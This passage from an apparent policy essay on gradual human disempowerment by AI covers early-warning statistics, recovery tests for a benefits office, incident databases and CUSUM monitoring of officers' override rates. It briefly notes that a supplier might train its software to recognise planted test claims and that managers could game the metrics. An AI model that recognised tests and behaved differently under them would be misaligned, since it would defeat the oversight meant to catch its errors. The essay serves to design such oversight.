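Several processes could produce such a reaction. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. These beliefs can lead people to organise, and the workers whose jobs AI threatens today may do so more effectively than earlier generations because they are often highly skilled. Psychologists have also found that when people feel something is limiting their freedom, they often try to regain it, a response called reactance. People might even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in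 social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

Other missing links could help or hurt. Countries have different institutions, so the European Union might cushion job losses that the United States would not. Early choices can also become hard to undo. Britain passed a law in 1846 to settle a dispute over incompatible railway gauges, and decisions about how to train and govern AI might last as long as that choice of gauge. People may grow attached to AI systems and defend them, which could set "AI-loyalists" against a resistance movement.

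Defenders of the gradual accounts have some good replies. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and argues that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as damage accumulates. In one of the paper's loops, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues could add that past strikes and revolts worked partly because rulers needed workers and soldiers, so their success is a poor guide to a world where AI has removed that need.

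Lock-in arguably supports the defenders' case too, because it could explain why a loss might be permanent. Jedlička also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. The critique doesn't estimate how strong resistance would be or specify when it would succeed.

Even so, much of the criticism is fair. The claim that self-correction weakens does not explain how quickly it weakens or why it would fail everywhere, and differences between countries make a permanent worldwide loss less likely. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by recording each organised attempt to limit an AI system, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a local ban, and checking whether the system changed as a result and whether the change lasted. If similar efforts achieved less each year, that would support the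 gradual accounts.

### Critical slowing down

Kasirzadeh notes that nobody yet knows what early signs would show that negative feedback was about to fail. One candidate from ecology is critical slowing down, in which an ecosystem recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches some kinds of tipping point. A marble in a bowl behaves similarly if the bowl slowly flattens. After each nudge, the marble wanders further and takes longer to roll back to the middle.

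Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, give the return time as 1 ÷ |λ|, where |λ| is the strength of the pull back to normal. As the pull approaches zero, the return time grows without limit. Researchers can look for this in ordinary records, without disturbing the system themselves. In a simple model, today's deviation from normal is a fraction φ of yesterday's plus a random nudge. The fluctuations then have

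Variance = variance of the nudges ÷ (1 − φ²)

If φ is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after a day, and the system's variance is 1.3 times that of the nudges. If φ rises to 0.9, the same recovery takes nearly a week, and the system's variance is 5.3 times that of the nudges, even though the nudges are no bigger. Each day also resembles the day before more closely, so autocorrelation rises. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two standard warning signals.

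The warning matters because some tipping points are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, after fertiliser turns a clear lake green, nutrients may have to fall far below the level at which it turned before the water clears again, an effect called hysteresis.

### A lake that recovered

In the best-known successful test, researchers used these signals to stop a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae). *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes how they gradually added nutrients to an experimental lake. They left a second lake alone and kept adding nutrients to a third.

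The researchers stopped adding nutrients to the experimental lake when its signals crossed limits they had set in advance. Algal pigments soon fell to levels like those in the untouched lake, while the third lake had a large bloom. *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017) reports that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The comparison lakes make this fairly convincing. But the researchers knew the cause of the bloom and could shut it off the same day. That is rarely possible in a farming district, and even less so with AI. Michael Pace, who led the study, said it would be better to keep nutrients out of lakes in the first place.

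In a related experiment, *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) compared different parts of a lake instead of relying only on a long record from one spot. They found that variation between the parts grew before a bloom, and found no such change in an untreated lake. A similar method for AI could compare many benefits offices at once, although offices differ for more reasons than patches of water do.

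### False alarms and misses

Outside such experiments, the signals have done much worse. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on plankton records from nine lakes. The best group of methods classified yearly records correctly 71 percent of the time, but the uncertainty range was 47 to 87 percent, so it may have done no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised about 90 percent of the records that led to a critical transition, but it also raised false alarms for at least 80 percent of those that did not. Many of the lakes' abrupt changes were not critical transitions, so the theory did not predict a warning before them.

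Honey bees are a more recent disappointment. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten Italian hives. Mites infested five of them, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. The signals often rose in the healthy hives as well. The table gives the chance that each measure would rank a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, where 50 percent is no better than guessing:

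| Measure | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten hives, but the simplest measure did best. In computer simulations of a colony, a year of data gave no reliable warning. Even under ideal conditions, the signals took about 1,600 days to become clear, whereas infested colonies can die within one or two years.

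Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a signal is useful only if the system is capable of the right kind of transition, the data are good enough to reveal the signal, and the signal distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't. The hives were capable of such a transition, but the signal largely failed to show which ones would collapse.

Neither the presence nor the absence of a warning signal is conclusive. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always give warnings although they have no critical transition. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that stable behaviour in one part of a complex system can hide the warning until very near the tipping point. A sudden shock can also push a system past its tipping point with no slowing beforehand.

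For AI, the data are poor and the theory may not apply. A quarterly indicator that began when ChatGPT came out would have about 16 values by now. Variance in officers' decisions could rise because claims had become more varied, or fall because officers had started approving whatever the software recommended. A drift may also have no tipping point, so human influence could shrink to nothing without any critical slowing down. These signals may be worth trying on systems that could suddenly fail, such as power grids or financial markets, but they are a weak basis for judging whether people can regain control of an institution.

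### Could the office take the work back?

Testing recovery directly is more informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence, so a test should examine the ways that remain. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes whether a risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a consideration. The five proposed tests below are for assessing recovery in a single institution, and nobody has validated them.

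- **Staff.** Give officers a random sample of claims without the AI system, and count how many officers decide them to the normal standard.
- **Time.** Have one district work by hand for a week, then calculate how long the whole office would need to return to its usual pace.
- **Cost.** Add up the extra salaries, training, new software and any penalty for ending the contract.
- **Legal power.** Draft the order that would suspend the AI system, and find out who would have to sign it and who owns the case files.
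- **Willingness.** Ask managers to write down what evidence would make them take work back, then check whether they do so when that evidence appears.

Two hypothetical offices each receive 2,000 claims a week and let AI settle 90 percent of them. An officer can decide 25 claims a week by hand, so each office would need 80 capable officers to manage without AI. In Office A, everyone decides claims unaided for one day a month. Sixty officers pass the staff test, and another 20 would need an eight-week refresher course. Office B stopped this practice years ago, and only 12 of its officers pass.

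| Test | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers able to resume the work | 60 of the 80 needed | 12 of the 80 needed |
| Time to full capacity | 8 weeks | About 2 years |
| Cost | 5% of a year's budget | 60% of a year's budget |
| Legal power | Can suspend the system with 30 days' notice | Supplier holds the files, and the contract has three years left |
| Willingness | Took back one type of claim last year after errors | Cancelled its last two trials to avoid longer queues |

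If both offices switched the system off, A would fall behind by 500 claims a week for eight weeks, a total of 4,000 claims, or two weeks' normal work. B's recovery would depend on how fast 12 people could teach others. If each capable officer could train two new ones a year without deciding fewer claims, B would have 36 capable officers after one year and 108 after two. By then it would have a backlog of about 146,000 claims, well over a year's work. Both offices would score the same on a measure of AI use.

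The results of the five tests should stay separate, because one failure can block recovery and an average could hide it. For example, eighty excellent officers can do little if the supplier won't release the files.

Office B's loss is serious but could be reversed in two years. If its last 12 capable officers retired, the office could no longer rebuild from within. Losing the last people who can teach the work is therefore the closest thing this office has to a point of no return. The office can count how many of them remain, whereas the date of irreversible loss in Sahoo's policy myopia model depends on poorly supported erosion rates.

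Willingness is the hardest result to interpret. Managers may refuse to take work back because the software makes better decisions than people did, which could be sensible. Refusal becomes a problem if they would refuse however the software performed, or if they can no longer judge its performance. Staying ready takes Office A's officers a day a month, about 5 percent of their time. A manager under pressure to cut costs could drop the practice and see no ill effect for years.

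Testing offices one at a time can also make recovery look easier than it is. Ten offices might each plan to rehire the same 50 retired officers in an emergency, and each plan would look sound on its own. But if all ten use the same AI supplier and it fails, they may need those officers in the same week. A ministry would have to test several offices together to find out how many could recover at the same time.

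## Building a monitoring system

Recovery tests take staff away from their normal work, so a ministry can't run them in every office all the time. It needs routine measurements that take less staff time and show which offices to examine. Incident databases are the best-known public records of harm from AI, but their rules exclude most gradual change.

### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors file news articles, court papers and other reports of harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system has a causal role if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until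 a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

Gradual change fails the first of these checks because the guide requires more than a general risk or trend. A study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases goes into a separate category called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because they had a backlog of reports that did not fit their definition of an incident, which they called "eventy". An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". If researchers measured a loss of skill across a hundred benefits offices, the database would therefore classify it as an issue, the same category it uses for security flaws that nobody has exploited.

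The rules allow some long episodes. If software wrongly refused the same kind of claim for two years, editors could record that as one incident and date it from the first known refusal. But if officers gradually stopped checking over two years, editors could not record that as an incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broader definition that includes any "circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm, even indirectly. A gradual loss of influence might qualify, but the OECD's method would probably miss it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then pick out the groups that describe harm from AI. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. A change that takes five years is unlikely to produce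 a burst of coverage in any one week.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents and warns that harms which accumulate are unlikely to appear in the incident databases it used, one of which defines an incident as "sudden". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same warning about dependency and subtle persuasion. All the accounts in that study came from journalists, litigants, regulators or other third parties, not from children.

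Incident counts can show that a problem exists, but they are also a poor guide to trends. The AI Incident Database grew from under 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022. AI may have become more harmful, but people may also have used it more or reported more of what went wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably undercounts most kinds of harm.

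Incident reports are still worth collecting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for them, such as preventing repeat incidents and discovering new risks. A benefits agency should investigate every wrongly refused payment it hears about, but it needs another method to find out whether its officers are losing influence.

### How public health tracks slow change

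Public health surveillance means collecting and analysing health data continuously and getting the results to people who can act on them. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) distinguishes passive surveillance, which relies on reports that others send in, from active surveillance, in which staff regularly contact clinics or the public. Passive surveillance is cheap, but the people running it have little control over what they receive. Active surveillance is more accurate but costs more. AI incident databases are passive, since they rely on submitted reports.

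One active method is to ask a new sample of people the same questions every year. The United States does this for smoking, drinking and exercise, and can detect changes in habits long before disease rates change. A cohort study, such as the one that followed British doctors, can also show how individuals change, but it shrinks as people drop out.

Sentinel surveillance collects data from a few places to estimate trends elsewhere. For example, a network of family doctors might agree to report every case of influenza, so that officials don't need data from every practice. This works well for large problems but can miss rare ones, because a new disease may first appear in a town where no doctor belongs to the network.

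How often to collect data depends on how quickly the problem changes and how quickly anyone could respond. Influenza needs rapid reports, while a yearly survey is often enough for smoking. If nobody will act on the results, the money is better spent on something else.

### A design for one benefits agency

Suppose an agency with 100 offices of 40 officers each is about to introduce AI recommendations. Nobody has validated the design below, and its numbers are illustrative. All 100 offices would keep the records that software can produce automatically. Ten sentinel offices would also do the more expensive tests. The ministry should choose the ten at random, from both large and small offices, because offices that volunteered would probably be unusually well run.

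| Component | What the agency records | Where and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure record | Who or what decided each claim, the software version, and whether an officer could change the result | All offices, continuously |
| Unaided test | Each officer's accuracy on 20 claims without AI | Sentinel offices, twice a year |
| Planted errors | The share officers catch, and the share of sound recommendations they reject | Sentinel offices, monthly |
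| Appeals | How many claimants appeal, how many win and how long it takes | All offices, quarterly |
| Interviews | Answers to the same questions from officers, claimants and people who abandoned a claim | Sentinel offices, yearly |
| Baseline | Test scores, appeals and interviews from the year before adoption | Once, then kept unchanged |

The unaided test has to stay equally difficult from year to year. If officers see the same claims every time, they will remember the answers, but a new set might be easier. The agency could keep a few claims secret and give each of them to different officers every year. If the average score rose on the new claims but not on the secret ones, the new claims were probably easier. When a change in the law alters the correct answers to some old claims, the agency should mark the break in its records.

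By pooling their results on planted errors, the sentinel offices could detect a decline that none of them could detect alone. If one office receives 50 planted errors a month and catches 80 percent of them, chance alone will typically move its result by about 6 percentage points from month to month. The pooled result for ten such offices, with 500 planted errors between them, would typically vary by about 2 points.

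If fewer appeals succeed, the first decisions may have improved, or the people who hear appeals may have started deferring to the same software. Claimants who expect to lose may not appeal. The agency should also take a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed and have experienced officers decide them again without seeing the AI's recommendation.

Researchers should follow the officers who worked in the sentinel offices during the baseline year, including those who later leave, and interview a new sample of claimants each year.

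The agency can't measure one part of the baseline, the normal override rate, before adoption, because officers have no AI recommendations to override yet. It could measure that rate during a closely supervised trial, planting errors to confirm that officers are checking the recommendations. It should keep the figure on record, since staff who join later may assume a lower rate is normal.

### A cumulative sum alarm

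Suppose officers overrode 20 percent of recommendations during the trial. Random variation typically moves the monthly figure by 2 percentage points, so one month at 18 percent is weak evidence of a real decline. A year of figures around 18 percent would be much stronger evidence, although no single month would look alarming.

A cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page first described in 1954, adds up small shortfalls like these. Each month the agency calculates

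S = max(0, previous S + shortfall − 1)

where the shortfall is 20 minus that month's override rate. Subtracting 1 means that very small shortfalls do not accumulate, and the total never goes below zero, so good months can't build up a credit that hides later bad ones. The agency investigates when S goes above 8.

If the rate falls by half a point every month, and there is no random variation, the chart gives an alarm in month 8:

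| Month | Override rate | Shortfall | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19.0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 17.0% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 16.5% | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.0 | 10.5 |

A simpler rule, investigating whenever the rate is 6 points below its average for the previous 12 months, would never give an alarm with this drift, even if the rate fell to zero over 40 months. The average falls along with the rate, and because those 12 months are on average 6.5 months in the past, the gap settles at 6.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 points. Measuring the 6-point fall from the fixed baseline of 20 would give an alarm in month 12, so most of the improvement comes from keeping the baseline fixed. Adding up the shortfalls brings the alarm forward another four months.

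Hospitals have tried this method on slow changes. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) applied it to births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, counting babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition. Between 2001 and 2004, the rate was 0.44 percent. In 2005, 27 of the 4,028 babies they included had low scores; the earlier rate would have produced about 18. The charts gave four alarms that year, two for first-time mothers and two for other mothers.

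This is encouraging but not conclusive. With the limits the researchers chose, chance alone would have produced one or two such alarms in that many births. Also, nobody responded to the alarms, because the researchers analysed the records afterwards, yet the rate still fell to slightly below its baseline after the last alarm in each group. If the hospital had used the charts and introduced new training after each alarm, the training might have got credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

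### False alarms and better software

A lower alarm level detects a real fall sooner but also gives more false alarms. *XCHART Statement*, a guide to statistical software, tabulates the average waiting times. For the benefits agency, they work out as follows:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms in one office | False alarms a year across 100 offices | Time to detect a lasting 2-point fall |
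|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 years | 10 | 6.4 months |
| 8 | 28 years | 4 | 8.4 months |
| 10 | 78 years | 1 | 10.4 months |

If each chart gives one false alarm in 28 years, an agency that charts 100 offices would have about four a year. It would have more if it also charted test scores and appeals.

The table assumes that random variation in one month is unrelated to variation in the next, and that the normal rate is 20 percent. If the normal rate is actually 19 percent, every ordinary month will register as slightly low, and the average wait for an alarm will drop from 28 years to about 27 months even if the officers never change. A baseline from a short trial can easily be off by a percentage point, so it is worth measuring it for a full year.

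Small offices need different limits. An office that reviews 400 recommendations a month would have random variation of about 2 points, but one that reviews 100 would have about 4. With that much variation, even an alarm level of 10 would give a false alarm about every two years.

An alarm can also be correct about the fall and still have a harmless cause, such as better software. Suppose that at first the AI is wrong about 200 of every 1,000 claims. Officers catch 180 of these errors and wrongly reject 20 sound recommendations, which gives the 20 percent override rate. The rate could fall to 16 percent in either of these ways:

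| Per 1,000 claims | At first | Better software | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 200 | 155 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 140 | 140 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| **Override rate** | **20%** | **16%** | **16%** |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 | 36 | 80 |

The chart of override rates would look the same whether the software had improved or officers were paying less attention, although wrong decisions would fall slightly in the first case and double in the second. Planted errors would distinguish the two cases, because officers would still catch about 90 percent of them if the software had improved but only 70 percent if they were paying less attention. The agency should use the override rate to decide where to look and the planted errors to find out what happened.

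If the software keeps improving, the alarm will keep going off. The agency could then adjust the expected override rate for the AI's measured error rate, much as hospitals adjust for how ill their patients are. Sibanda and Sibanda tried such an adjustment, but it fitted poorly, so they analysed first-time mothers separately instead. They also warn that a good adjustment can become outdated as medical practice changes. The agency should publish the original chart next to the adjusted one. If it only lowers the expected rate after every alarm, it will lose track of how far the override rate has fallen in total.

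### Responding to an alarm

Sibanda and Sibanda recommend agreeing in advance on how to respond, and checking the data first. At the benefits agency, for example, a software update might have changed what counts as an override. If the data are right, the office could plant 100 extra errors over the next month. This would require few resources and would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90 percent from one of 70 percent.

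If officers have become less attentive, the office could have them write down their own decision before they see the AI's. When several offices have the same problem, the ministry could choose half of them at random to start first. The other half would be a comparison group, which would avoid the uncertainty in the Bristol data about whether the remedy caused a recovery.

Sahoo proposes a stronger response for AI that affects culture. If any part of the cultural index falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators must carry out a review, and the organisations that deployed the AI bear the burden of proof. This helps when a company holds most of the evidence, because the company can't delay action by withholding data. But it is hard to prove that a product did not cause a slow cultural change, and chance variation alone would trigger some reviews.

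The 12-month limit also has the same weakness as the moving average. If the limit is 7 points, a score that falls 6 points a year will never trigger a review, even after losing 18 points in three years. Sahoo argues that under this system cultural harm couldn't spread to politics and the economy undetected for longer than the review period, but that is true only if scores fall fast enough to exceed the limit. The proposal includes a fixed minimum for diversity, which would eventually catch a slow fall in that part of the index. Fixed minimums for the other parts would be a sensible addition.

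The strength of the agency's response should depend partly on whether an office could take the work back from the software. An office that could do so within weeks can wait for the results of the extra planted errors. An office with only a few capable officers left should stop expanding its use of AI while it investigates, because it may lose those officers before the investigation ends. One alarm would rarely justify suspending the software immediately, since the alarm might be due to chance and the suspension would cause long delays for claimants.

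### Costs and gaming

The unaided test is probably the largest expense. An officer who decides 25 claims a week by hand would need about eight working days a year for two tests of 20 claims each. That comes to 32,000 days across the agency, or 3,200 if only the ten sentinel offices take part. The agency could reduce that time further by using some live claims, which officers have to decide anyway.

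Monitoring also needs experienced people to write the test claims and check the answers, and the offices may need the same people to train beginners. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* describes a similar problem with aid donors who set up their own surveillance systems, paid more than the government and weakened the health ministries they meant to help. Borrowing senior officers for a few weeks a year would be safer than hiring them permanently.

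People may also try to make the numbers look better. Suppose managers tell inattentive officers to keep the override rate at 20 percent. The officers could comply by rejecting 60 sound recommendations per 1,000 claims instead of 20. The chart would return to normal, but wrong final decisions would rise from 80 to 120, three times the original number. Sahoo's minimum override rate would create this incentive.

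Managers could also warn officers when planted errors were due, or move their best staff to the sentinel offices. The supplier might train its software to recognise test claims. An independent body should therefore choose the test claims and keep them secret until the test is over. Not basing anyone's pay or promotion on the results would also help, although managers will always have some interest in looking good.

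### Who should set the limits

Choosing an alarm level means deciding which kind of mistake matters more. Managers would probably set the level too high if they decided alone, because false alarms mostly burden them and missed alarms mostly harm claimants. Statisticians can calculate how often each level would be wrong, but they have no special authority to decide which errors are acceptable.

Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies set the limits for the cultural index. Members would be chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for groups such as linguistic minorities, and the assemblies' decisions would bind regulators. Sahoo acknowledges that organised interests could capture an assembly and that some governments lack the capacity to run one. On a more modest scale, a benefits agency could have a panel of claimants, officers and members of the public choose a limit from a table like the one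 above before monitoring starts. Any later change should apply only to future data, so that nobody can cancel an alarm by raising the limit.

### Getting the data

A record of everything an officer delegates to AI also shows how that officer works, so an employer could use it to rank or dismiss people. Officers who feared this would probably hide their use of AI. An independent statistics office could store the individual records under code numbers and give managers only the totals for each office.

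The agency could calculate each officer's exposure score every month and then delete the detailed conversation logs, so each officer's ten-year record would be only 120 numbers. Without the logs, researchers could not recalculate the scores if they later found a better way to weight decisions. A small group of volunteers could agree to have their logs kept longer for that purpose.

The purchase contract for the software should also give the agency the logs, notice of every new version and permission to plant errors, because a supplier has much less reason to agree to these terms once the agency depends on it.

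Researchers who study the public's use of AI have no such contract. The companies hold the data, and privacy restrictions prevented even *Who's in Charge?* from linking conversations by the same person. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers to share their chat histories every few months. The volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, but they could share histories from several companies and also take tests without AI help.

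Outside evaluators already have some access to AI companies' models. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). Under terms like these, a company could block a result it disliked.

Evaluators embedded at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could solve some of the practical problems if they were free to publish. They could calculate exposure scores before the company deletes its logs, and check that it has not changed a definition during the monitoring period. But outside evaluations have mostly had other aims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about models' capabilities and safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March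 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside four companies over one month.

Long-term measurement would need different terms. The evaluators would need permission to study how consenting customers use the AI, and funding for perhaps ten years. They would also need the right to keep the results if the company ended the agreement, since two years of data can't show a change that takes eight. They would have to stay independent of the people they worked with every day.

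A company's logs can show how much someone delegates to its AI, but not whether that person can still do the work alone or get an institution to change a decision. Evaluators with access to these logs could supply exposure scores for volunteers, while other researchers test those abilities separately. Volunteers who use several assistants would have to agree to share data from each company, and those who run an open model on their own computer would have to record their own use.
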